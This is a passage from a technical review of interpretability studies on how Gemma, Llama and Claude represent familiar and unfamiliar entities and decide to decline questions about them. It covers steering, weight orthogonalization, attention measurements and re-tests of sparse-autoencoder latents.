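| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800 to 1,000 | Stray characters, then a soccer player called Leo Barnhart |
| 1,100 | Connects Leo Barnhart with baseball |
| 1,200 | A word fragment, then an apology |

On this question, the model starts to decline at an α somewhere between 100 and 200, well below the range that the researchers used. But at 500, which is inside that range, it states a profession that is wrong for a dataset of basketball players, without giving a birthplace or declining. From about 700, the replies start to break down. This is only one question, but it shows that the fraction of abstentions measured at a single α can depend on which value the researchers chose and how they classify odd replies.

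The result is also hard to interpret because the experiment adds the direction both at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens just before the reply begins. The hypothesis is that the model recognises the entity at the end of its name and that this information later affects the reply. By the tokens just before the reply, the model may already be preparing to answer or decline, so a direction could have a strong effect there without having anything to do with how the model processes a name. The near-total abstention shows that adding the direction in both places at once can control the reply, but not how much of the effect starts at the entity.

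The modest effect of the known-entity latent also fits poorly with a simple account in which the two latents act as opposite ends of one switch. If the model declined whenever recognition was missing, a strong recognition signal should usually have made it answer. The edit may have fallen short because the selected latent carries only part of that signal, or because the unknown-entity latent stayed active and kept the model declining. The Wilson Brown example shows that the edit can work, but it was a chosen example, so the average effect is a better guide to how well the edit usually works.

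### Removing the direction from the weights

Adding a large multiple of a direction to the residual stream can make a model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. Removing the direction avoids this particular problem because the experimenter adds nothing. If the model then abstains less often, part of its usual computation probably relied on that direction.

Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction by weight orthogonalization. Every attention head, every MLP block and the embedding table has a matrix that determines what it writes to the residual stream. Each row of such a matrix is a vector in the stream, and the component's output is a weighted sum of these rows. For a direction d of length one, the edit subtracts from each row w the part that lies along d:

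w_new = w − (w·d)d

If d = (0.6, 0.8) and a row w = (5, 0), then w·d = 3 and the new row is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Its projection on d is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. When every row has a projection of zero, so does any weighted sum of the rows. After the researchers have changed all the matrices this way, no component can write along d, so the stream has a projection of zero on d at every token in every layer.

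The edited Gemma 2 2B declined far fewer of the questions about unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the direction "plays a crucial role in the model's knowledge refusal behavior". The drop is the most important result for their view because it doesn't depend on pushing the residual stream to twice its usual length. Together with the steering results, it shows that the model abstains more when the direction is added and less when it is deleted, which wouldn't happen if the direction merely tracked familiarity.

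The edit removes d from the whole prompt and from the reply as the model writes it, so it would also disrupt any other feature that overlaps with d. The study uses ten random latents as controls for steering but reports no equivalent control for deleting random directions. It also doesn't report how the edit affected the accuracy of answers about known entities. If deleting d damaged many behaviours at once, a fall in abstention would be weaker evidence for the role of familiarity.

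We also can't tell from the edit where the direction matters. Abstention would fall if the model used d at the entity token to register an unfamiliar name, which would make d a familiarity direction that the model relies on. It would also fall if the model used d at the end of the prompt to start an apology, in which case d might be closer to the "can't answer" features in Claude. Ferrando and colleagues offer some evidence for a role at the name itself, since steering there changes how much later attention heads attend to it.

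### Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B

Ferrando and colleagues repeated the work on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, because a result about one latent in one small model could be an accident of that model or its SAE. In both models, the latents that best separate known from unknown entities, and that generalise best across the four entity types, are again in the middle layers. They reasonably count this agreement as support for their approach, since the two model families have different architectures and different groups trained their SAEs with different methods.

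The effects on abstention were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama than in Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 9B, the paper describes the same pattern as in the 2B model but with "less pronounced effects". It shows the rates for all three models without printed values, so we can't tell exactly how much weaker the effects are. The song test gives a rough idea of the quality of the latents. The gap between how often the unknown-entity and known-entity latents fire on new songs is 47 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B but only 33 in Gemma 2 9B, mainly because the larger model's known-entity latent fires on 22% of songs that the model shouldn't know. Llama's gap is 63 points, so poor latents are not the obvious explanation for its weaker results.

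The Llama chat model already declined a large share of the questions about unknown entities before any edit, which left little room for an increase, so the researchers also steered it on questions about known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Llama decline more often, and orthogonalizing the weights against that direction made it decline less often, as in Gemma. But steering with the known-entity latent did not make Llama decline less.

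A lack of room for change can't explain that last result, because a model that declines most of the time could decline much less often. The known-entity latent may be a poor measure of what Llama knows, or Llama's abstention may respond to signs of unfamiliarity but not much to signs of familiarity. Llama's unknown-entity latent is also less specific than Gemma's, firing on 2.6% of tokens in ordinary web text, compared with 0.5% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.9% in Gemma 2 9B. It passed the 2% filter only because the researchers applied the filter to different text.

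The pattern is therefore uneven across the models:

| Edit to the chat model | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the unknown-entity direction | Declines almost always | Same pattern, weaker | Declines more |
| Delete the unknown-entity direction | Declines much less | Same pattern, weaker | Declines less |
| Add the known-entity direction | Declines slightly less | Same pattern, weaker | No decrease |

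The evidence that unfamiliarity promotes declining holds up in all three models, but the evidence that familiarity suppresses declining is weak in Gemma and absent in Llama. The circuit that Anthropic reported in Claude depends on this second effect, because declining is the default there and recognising an entity has to inhibit it.

### Did chat training reuse what the base model had?

Gemma and Llama learn to decline during chat training, but the latents come from SAEs that Google and the Llama Scope researchers trained on the base models. Ferrando and colleagues therefore argue that chat training repurposed an existing representation, and they cite earlier studies that found other cases of fine-tuning reusing existing mechanisms. On this account, a base model learns to detect unfamiliar names because this helps it predict text. Chat training then only has to connect this signal to declining,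 which is presumably easier than building a second detector.

There is good evidence that the base models already separate familiar from unfamiliar entities. The latents were found with base-model dictionaries and base-model labels, so the chat data can't have created this separation. Adding or deleting the directions also changes how often the chat models decline, so the directions keep some of their meaning after chat training.

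It is less clear whether chat training created the link between the direction and declining. A weaker link might already have existed in the base models, which learn from a great deal of text in which people say that they don't know something or that a detail is unavailable. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues titled "Base LLMs refuse too", but they measured abstention only in the chat models. One could test this by putting the same questions to the base models in a chat format, applying the same edits, and comparing the effect with that in the chat models.

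The method also favours the conclusion, because a search through base-model dictionaries can find only directions that the base model already had. It would miss a familiarity detector that appeared during chat training, even if that detector had more influence on the reply. The orthogonalization result is the best answer to this objection. Deleting the old direction from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B sharply reduced abstention, but it should have made little difference if the model relied mainly on a new, separate signal. The effects are weaker in Llama and the larger Gemma, so such a signal could have more influence there.

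## How the Gemma features affect recall and stated confidence

Adding the unknown-entity direction makes Gemma 2 2B decline. Ferrando and colleagues found that the direction also makes later attention heads attend less to the name. Those heads normally retrieve facts about the entity, so the model would have less information to answer with. In the mechanism proposed for Claude, recognition instead acts on the "can't answer" features.

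### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described factual recall in three steps.

1. The early layers add attributes of the entity to the stream at the entity token.
2. Information about the entity and about the requested relation (such as "plays the sport of") moves to the last position of the prompt.
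3. Attention heads working at that position extract the attribute that answers the prompt.

The extracting heads select a fact rather than passing along whatever is most prominent. When a head's output ranked the correct attribute first, the stream at the entity token ranked it about 1,000th on average. The heads also depend on the first step, since replacing the entity's stream with its version from an early layer cut the extraction rate by up to half.

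Some attention heads specialise in one kind of fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe a sports head, L22H15 (head 15 in layer 22). On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the part of its output that comes from the name ranks basketball, the correct sport, first.

How much a head copies from a token depends on a query, computed from the stream at the position that is reading, and a key, computed from the stream at the token being read:

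score = query · key

weight on a token = e^score / sum of e^score over all the tokens the head can read

head output = sum of weight × value over those tokens

A token's value is what the head would copy from it if the head attended to nothing else. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, and the name scores 2 while the other scores 0. The name then gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. If an edit changes the name's key so that its score falls to 0, its weight falls to 50%, and the head copies less about the entity even though the name token still carries the facts.

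### Locating recall in Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to find these steps in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This method copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. They ran a prompt about a known entity and saved its states, then ran the same prompt about an unknown entity and replaced one state with the saved one. If the known entity's answer then becomes the more likely output, the copied state carried information needed to produce that answer. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information is at each stage.

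They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. If the known player's team is the Lakers and the model would otherwise have said Warriors, the measure is

recovered difference = (Lakers logit − Warriors logit, after patching) / (Lakers logit − Warriors logit, known-entity run)

For example, if the gap is 4 in the known-entity run and 3 after patching, the patch scores 0.75. A score of 1 means the patch restores the full gap, and a score of 0 means the model gives the two teams equal probability. If the unpatched gap in this example is −2, a patch with no effect scores −0.5, not 0.

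The pattern is similar in both Gemma models and for all four entity types. Early heads gather the parts of the name at the entity token, and later heads move attributes from there to the final position. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these later heads, L18H5 and L20H3, matter for every type. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", while L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both promote words connected with reggae and Jamaica.

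### Attention to known and unknown names

Attention heads L18H5 and L20H3 attend more to the entity token when the entity is known. This doesn't show that the familiarity latents are responsible, because known and unknown names differ in many other ways. Ferrando and colleagues therefore steered the residual stream at the entity token and measured attention again. Steering with the unknown-entity latent lowered attention to known names, and steering with the known-entity latent raised attention to unknown names. The changes were larger in attribute-extraction heads than in other heads. For comparison, the researchers also steered with a random vector of the same length and with random SAE latents.

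They then tested the average change across all later heads in three models, using 100 prompts and comparing each familiarity latent with ten random latents from the same layer. The steering coefficient α was 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
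|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B, but the second-best one passed 9 of 10 tests. The latent that lowers attention may therefore not be the one that best separates known from unknown entities. The counts don't show how large the changes are, and the ten tests in a cell aren't independent because they all use the same familiarity latent.

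The attention edit in Gemma 2 2B was much milder than the edit that produced near-total abstention. In Che and Li's measurements on the chat model, α = 100 raises the unknown-entity latent's reading by about 28. A typical known entity starts near zero, so the edit would raise its reading to about 28. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the unedited readings had a 99th percentile of 25.4 and a maximum of 31.7. The attention edit therefore makes a famous name look about as unfamiliar as the most extreme natural cases, whereas the usual abstention edit moves the reading at least four times as far. The smaller change makes the attention result more relevant to ordinary processing, though the reading for a typical unknown name is only about 5.

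The evidence is weaker for the link between attention and recall. Ferrando and colleagues infer that lower attention impairs the extraction of attributes, which is plausible given what these heads do, but they measured how steering affects attention, not how often the model then gets the fact wrong. Steering also changes both the keys and the values at the entity token, so any loss of recall could come partly from changes in what the heads copy.

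Che and Li tested recall more directly, using entities with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* (BFP4F). Across 500 such pairs, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name rather than the rare one. Copying the whole stream at the entity token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered almost all of this gain (10.6 points). Copying only the known-entity latent's value had no detectable effect on accuracy (a change of −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 1.6). They didn't test the unknown-entity latent, which could still affect recall at ordinary values.

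The attention results also don't match the abstention results in the larger models. In Llama, the known-entity latent raised attention to unknown names but did not make the chat model decline less. In Gemma 2 9B, the unknown-entity latent hardly lowered attention, but steering with it increased abstention somewhat. If these latents affected abstention only by changing attention, the two effects should appear together. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the abstention experiments used larger edits in Gemma and also edited the tokens at the end of the prompt, but it gives some reason to think that the latents don't affect abstention through attention alone.

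### Asking the model whether it is sure

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect a model's answers about its own knowledge. They asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." and subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". A difference of 2 means that "Yes" is about 7 times as likely as "No", and a difference of 1 means that it is about 3 times as likely.

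Steering known entities with the unknown-entity latent reduced the difference, and steering unknown entities with the known-entity latent increased it, though the researchers describe the second effect as slight. For comparison, they also steered with a random latent using the same coefficient. The latents for known and unknown entities had similar effects in Gemma 2 9B.

Even without steering, the model favoured "Yes" for unknown entities, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to its knowledge. The known-entity latent made this worse by pushing the model further towards "Yes". The test also shows that the latents can influence an answer that doesn't require the model to recall any particular attribute, but it doesn't show how. Later layers might respond to the familiarity signal itself or to how many facts the attention heads retrieved.

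### A latent that predicts wrong answers

Gemma can recognise an entity without being able to answer a particular question about it. For example, it might correctly recall a film's director and release date but get its length wrong. The film would still count as known. A signal that depended only on the film would be the same for all three questions, so a latent must also reflect the requested attribute to predict the error.

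Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a latent at the end of the prompt, where the model could have combined information about the whole question. They used the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, because an SAE for it was available. They removed the questions that the model declined. For each latent, they computed a t-statistic, which is the difference between its average activations on correctly and incorrectly answered questions, divided by the standard error of that difference. As with the familiarity latents, they ranked each latent by its worst result across the entity types. They left out basketball players because the model declined almost all of those questions.

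The best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 73.2, where chance is 50. In ordinary text, it is active where information is missing, such as when the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or the police have not disclosed someone's condition. It is called an "unknown" latent, but it is separate from the unknown-entity latent and comes from a different model. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B has similar latents.

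Some of the latent's predictive power may still come from familiarity. Most correct answers presumably concern known entities, so even a pure detector of unfamiliar names would predict errors better than chance. The most useful figure would be the AUROC for questions about known entities alone. Removing the declined questions could instead make the latent look worse than it is, because the sample probably lacks the cases where the model was most uncertain.

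Ferrando and colleagues tested the latent as a classifier, so their results are evidence that it tracks errors, but not that it makes the model decline. The results do show that a chat model can carry information about a likely mistake and still answer. This could matter for cases like Claude's false answer about Karpathy's papers.

### One process or two?

Differences in method may explain why the evidence from Gemma concerns fact retrieval, while the evidence from Claude concerns features that make the model decline to answer. The original attribution graphs for Claude hold attention patterns fixed, so they could not have shown an unfamiliar name lowering attention. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that, for many prompts, the reason heads attend where they do is the central part of the computation. Ferrando and colleagues examined attention but did not trace which later features start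 an apology.

Blocked retrieval alone can't explain why a model declines, since Claude had no facts about Michael Batkin and still guessed pickleball when it completed the unformatted sentence. A chat model also needs a mechanism that turns a lack of facts into a decline, and Claude's circuit could be that mechanism. When a name is familiar, attention heads would bring its attributes to the end of the prompt, where they would activate the "known answer" features and suppress the "can't answer" features. Few attributes would arrive for an unfamiliar name, so the "can't answer" features would not be suppressed. Blocked retrieval and Claude's circuit would then be an early and a late stage of the same process.

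Alternatively, heads could copy a signal of unfamiliarity from the name to the end of the prompt, where it would directly promote declining. The loss of recall would then accompany declining rather than cause it. This would require some heads to keep attending to unfamiliar names, because a head that ignores the name can't copy the signal from it.

The order in which components act in other open models fits the single process reasonably well. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026) studied ten chat models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama, and found that the heads and MLP blocks that promote abstaining generally act later than those that promote answering. Even when the model went on to abstain, support for answering kept building until about 80% of the way through the layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so its extraction heads in layers 18 and 20 would come before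 that point. But the study used questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary context, not questions about unknown entities.

An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by separately varying how much the heads attend to a name and what information they take from it. Kamath and colleagues did something similar in Claude, using a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. They edited "correct answer" features only in the keys that certain heads use, and this changed which option Claude chose.

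One test for the chat version of Gemma would be to ask about a known entity but give the attribute-extraction heads the keys from a matched unknown entity, leaving the values unchanged. The heads would retrieve less, but the edit would add no signal of unfamiliarity for them to copy. If Gemma declined, blocked retrieval would be enough to cause declining, as the single-process explanation predicts. If it made up an answer, declining would need a separate signal. A second edit would raise the unknown-entity latent at the name while holding attention fixed. If Gemma then declined, the signal could cause declining without reducing attention. If both edits made Gemma decline, the model would have two routes to declining.

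Attention knockout is a simpler edit but less informative here. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) uses it to set the attention from the final token to the entity's name to zero, which would block both the facts and any familiarity signal. Chughtai and colleagues found that facts can pass through the tokens between the name and the end of the prompt, so even a more selective edit would have to block that path too. Kamath and colleagues needed to edit fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the others, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate. If Gemma still answered correctly after the key edit, it might have retrieved the facts another way.

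## The case that steering a feature does not show that the model uses it

In October 2026, Che and Li published a re-test of the Gemma latents. They confirmed that the latents separate known from unknown entities and that steering with the unknown-entity latent makes Gemma 2 2B decline to answer. But abstention hardly changed when they set the latents only to values that occur on ordinary questions. They conclude that the latents can control abstention, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model uses them. The same caution applies to Claude, where Anthropic's researchers also had to push activations well above their natural levels.

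### Reproducing the original results

On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. The second score is modest, since the latent misranks about a quarter of pairs made up of one entity from each class.

When Che and Li repeated the published steering at α = 400, abstention on unknown entities rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. It rose for all four entity types, by 42 percentage points for songs and 52 for films. Replies that rejected the entity or the premise increased from 43 to 105, and replies that expressed uncertainty increased from 52 to 116, so the edit did more than trigger one stock apology.

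An OpenAI model classified the replies without seeing which edit had produced each one. Against two human annotators on 574 replies, its average accuracy across abstentions and other replies was 94%. The steering effect is therefore real, although smaller than the original phrase search suggested.

### Natural and extreme values

On unedited questions about unknown entities, the latent's median reading at the entity token is 4.8, and 95% of readings are below 15.8. The published steering raises the latent to about 117.8, nearly four times the highest unedited reading. Che and Li tested whether the size of the edit mattered by setting the latent to one of two values on 400 new questions about unknown entities. They edited only the entity token and kept everything else the same.

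| Latent's value at the entity token | Abstentions out of 400 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 (37.0%) | – |
| 15.5 (near the natural 95th percentile) | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 points |
| 117.8 (reached by the published steering) | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 points |

The 95% interval for the effect at the natural value is −1.2 to 4.2 points, so an effect of 5 points or more is unlikely. Only the extreme value clearly increased abstention.

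The extreme value also had a much smaller effect here than in the published steering, which raised abstention by 46 points. The two experiments used different questions from the same pool, but the main difference is that the published method also edits the tokens after the name. Roughly three quarters of its effect therefore seems to depend on those later tokens, which largely answers the earlier question of how much of the effect starts at the entity.

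The test is limited because every question was about an unknown entity. Raising the latent from 5 to 15.5 makes an unfamiliar name look more unfamiliar. If later layers respond only to whether the latent is active, the increase would have little effect even if the model relied on the latent. A better test starts with a known entity and sets the latent to the value it has for an unknown one, as Che and Li did in a separate experiment described below.

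The effect might also be weak because edits within the natural range are too small to change any behaviour. To check this, Che and Li built a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting the direction to its average value on the refusal prompts raised refusal by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts (95% interval 18 to 39). An edit within the natural range can therefore have a large effect. But they made this edit at the last token of the prompt, where it is presumably easier to influence the reply than at the entity's name.

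The alias test, in which Che and Li asked about the same entity by a common and a rare name, is a better control for location. Copying the whole stream at the entity token restored the lost accuracy, so the information needed for recall was available there. Copying only the known-entity latent's value did not restore it, even though common names raise this latent. The latent therefore tracked the difference between the prompts but didn't carry the information that mattered for recall. Because the test measures accuracy, it doesn't show whether the latent affects abstention.

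### Large edits in other steering experiments

Effective edits were also much larger than natural changes in two tasks unrelated to familiarity. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used function vectors to steer a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. A function vector averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. As a reference, they copied the natural state from a correct prompt into every layer from the steering layer onward. The function vectors produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the effect fell below 2% in both models.

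The ratio for the Gemma latent is similar. Its reading differs by an average of 4.6 between the matched known and unknown entities that Che and Li used. The published steering moves it by about 113, or about 25 times as much.

In the experiments on verbs and translation, however, copying the complete natural state at the steering layer alone also had almost no effect. A natural-sized function vector might therefore have failed because changing that one layer isn't enough, whatever the direction. The latent's failure in the alias test is more informative, because copying the complete state at one location did work there.

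Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under assumptions that fit most practical models, almost surely no prompt produces the same internal states as steering. There are only countably many prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding almost any vector misses all of them. The result is not decisive against steering, because it applies to small edits as well as large ones. Even the edits that Che and Li made within the natural range produce states that probably no prompt could, and Che and Li acknowledge that giving one latent a natural value doesn't make the whole stream natural. Naturalness is therefore a matter of degree, and an edit within the natural range is better evidence about ordinary processing than one outside it, though still imperfect.

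### Installation, removal and rescue

In the main experiment, Che and Li matched each question about a known entity (c₀) with a question of the same type about an unknown entity (c₁). Z₀ and Z₁ are the feature's natural values on these two questions. Y(c, z) is 1 if the model abstains on question c when the feature has value z, and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over the pairs gives the natural contrast, which is how much more often the model abstains on unknown entities when nobody edits it:

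natural contrast = average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the question about the known entity, and removal does the reverse. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / natural contrast

removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / natural contrast

An installation strength of 1 means that the feature's natural value is enough to make the model abstain on known entities as often as on unknown ones. A removal strength of 1 means that setting the feature to its known-entity value lowers the model's abstention rate on unknown entities to its rate on known ones.

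Downstream rescue has two steps. The experimenters first edit an earlier layer so that the model abstains less often on unknown entities. They then leave that edit in place and restore the feature to its natural value in a later layer:

rescue = (abstention after restoring − abstention with the earlier edit alone) / (natural abstention − abstention with the earlier edit alone)

If all of the lost abstention returns, the rescue strength is 1, which suggests that the earlier edit affected abstention through this feature. Che and Li use installation to measure whether a feature is sufficient for the behaviour. They take the larger of removal and rescue as their measure of use.

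Across 148 pairs, the unedited Gemma 2 2B abstained on 45 of the known entities and 86 of the unknown ones, a natural contrast of 41 responses, or 27.7 percentage points. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value turned 13 answers into abstentions and 8 abstentions into answers, for a net increase of 5 abstentions. The installation strength is therefore 5/41 = 0.122.

They ran the same tests on dense directions (class-mean differences) at layer 15 in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, using 400 pairs for Llama. The table gives the strengths with 95% intervals.

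| Feature edited at the entity token | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma unknown-entity latent | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | – |
| Gemma known-entity latent | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | – |
| Gemma dense direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Llama dense direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

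The intervals for the two latents are wide. Installing the unknown-entity latent changed 21 responses. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the net change would have had a standard deviation of √21, or about 4.6 responses, so a net change of 5 could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with the latent carrying a third of the natural contrast. We can't conclude that the latent carries less than the dense direction under installation, because the two intervals overlap heavily. The difference is clearer for removal, where both latents' intervals lie entirely below the dense direction's. Halving the width of the intervals would take about 600 pairs.

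Che and Li also didn't run rescue on the latents. Removal and rescue can give very different results for the same feature, so the results show only that the latents' use strengths are at least 0.07 and 0.20. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that neither latent explains most of Gemma's abstention by itself, but much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use them.

### Why Gemma and Llama give opposite results

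The dense directions matter because they separate the concept of familiarity from one particular SAE latent. An SAE latent and a dense direction can differ a lot even when they have the same label. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts in the Gemma 2 2B chat model into SAE features and almost never recovered the features for the matching concept. In Che and Li's tests, natural values of the dense directions did change abstention in both models.

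In Llama, installing the direction raised abstentions on known entities from 120 of 400 to 280, close to the 299 for unknown entities, but removing it lowered the 299 only to 287. In Gemma, removing the direction had the larger effect. It reduced abstentions by a net 25, while installing the direction increased them by a net 11.

Suppose that an unfamiliar name produces two signals, A and B, and a familiar name produces neither. If either signal is enough to make the model decline, adding A to a known entity makes it decline, but removing A from an unknown entity changes nothing because B is still there. This matches Llama. If the model declines only when both signals are present, adding A to a known entity changes nothing, but removing A from an unknown entity makes the model answer. This is closer to Gemma, where retrieved facts about a known entity might keep the model answering even after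 a signal of unfamiliarity is added.

The rescue results fit this explanation for Gemma but not for Llama. If the earlier edit removed both signals, restoring A would bring back abstention only in the model that needs just one of them. Restoring the direction recovered only 2 of Gemma's 22 lost abstentions, as expected, but it also recovered only 13 of Llama's 50, a rate that should have been high under this explanation. The earlier edit may have affected those 50 replies by a route that bypasses the direction. The edit was also fairly weak, removing only about a sixth of Llama's abstentions.

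Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may compensate for an edit, which would make the removal and rescue figures too low. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the output of one attention layer during factual recall and found that another layer partly took over its role. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads and to ordinary training text. But nobody has measured compensation in the abstention experiments, so it remains a possible explanation for Llama's low removal strength. Compensation would less easily explain the latents' low installation strengths, since installation adds a signal.

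Copying an internal state can reproduce an output through components that are normally dormant, as Makelov and colleagues found in work cited by *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They demonstrated this inside MLP blocks, and Che and Li argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to it. Still, Llama's high installation strength of 0.89 is best read as evidence that an ordinary value at the entity token can trigger abstention, and not yet as evidence that abstention is normally triggered this way.

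### Testing one latent at a time

The weak results could also mean that familiarity is spread over several latents. Che and Li's positive example used 147 features that other researchers had linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They copied the features' values between singular and plural sentences, such as those beginning "The nurse" and "The nurses". The installation and removal strengths were both about 0.95, and rescue was 0.88. SAE features can therefore pass these tests, but Che and Li tested no comparable group for familiarity, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.12 is partly due to comparing 147 features with one.

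Absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, is one reason to expect a single latent to be incomplete. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the general latent can still look precise in a list of its strongest activations. Absorption could be why the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B failed to activate on nearly half of the newly released songs. To check this with the method Barez and colleagues describe, one would look for names on which a familiarity probe responds strongly but the latent doesn't, and then see whether another active latent points in a similar direction to the probe.

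Choosing latents by how well they separate the two classes, as Ferrando and colleagues did, may also be a problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that scores based only on observed activations generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Activations on natural prompts show how the model responds to the variation in those prompts, but an edit can move the residual stream in a direction along which those activations hardly vary. Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. Predictions from a linear probe had the correct sign in 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, had the correct sign in 91–97%. A latent that ranks lower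 on separation could therefore have more influence on abstention, and gradients would be a better way to find it.

Removing features one at a time can be misleading, because removing several together can do damage that no single removal does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to concern philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled some of these replies with placeholder words. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed along random directions that distorted the stream equally. The edits were large, so this evidence has the same weakness as other evidence from strong steering.

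Testing more latents won't necessarily support the original interpretation. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) found a similar entity latent in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, but steering with it did not improve how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Removing 200 latents at once had a large effect compared with removing random ones, but it mostly made the model confabulate. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to none. A strong effect from a group of latents may therefore come from damage to recall, which an experiment that counted only refusals could miss. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found in several other tasks that controlling a set of SAE features doesn't guarantee control of the behaviour either.

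The result can also depend on how the new values are written into the stream. In the agreement example, Che and Li tried a second method that matched the requested feature readings far more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the stream as input, not the SAE's reading of it, so matching that reading more accurately did not make the behaviour more natural. Che and Li tested the two Gemma latents only by adding a multiple of the decoder direction, and other methods of setting the same reading might give different strengths.

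### One token or the whole model

The strongest remaining evidence that Gemma uses the unknown-entity direction is that deleting it from the weights, called orthogonalisation, made the model decline far less often. This result is compatible with a removal strength of 0.07 because removal changes the latent at one token in one layer, whereas orthogonalisation deletes the direction at every token and layer, including while the model writes its reply.

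Che and Li's refusal direction shows how much this can matter. They tried several ways of removing it on the same 100 prompts.

| Edit to the refusal direction | Where | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Set to its average on prompts that ask for an answer | One token, one layer | −6 points (−11 to −2) |
| Set to zero | One token, one layer | −5 points (−10 to −1) |
| Set to zero | Every token and layer | −45 points (−55 to −35) |

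The third row shows that refusal can depend heavily on this direction, although the first two rows alone might suggest that it hardly does. Setting the direction to zero had a similar effect to setting it to a natural average, so the choice of value doesn't explain the difference. Refusal could also depend heavily on the unknown-entity latent despite Che and Li's weak removal results, so those results do not refute the orthogonalisation result.

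Che and Li's results bear on where the direction matters, which the deletion alone can't show. They looked for an effect at the name and found at most a modest one for either latent. The direction might instead matter mainly at the end of the prompt or during the reply, which would fit the much larger steering effect when the edit includes later tokens. An experimenter could narrow this down by deleting the direction in every layer at the entity token alone and, separately, at the later tokens alone. If the first edit greatly reduced abstention, the case that the model uses a familiarity signal would be much stronger.

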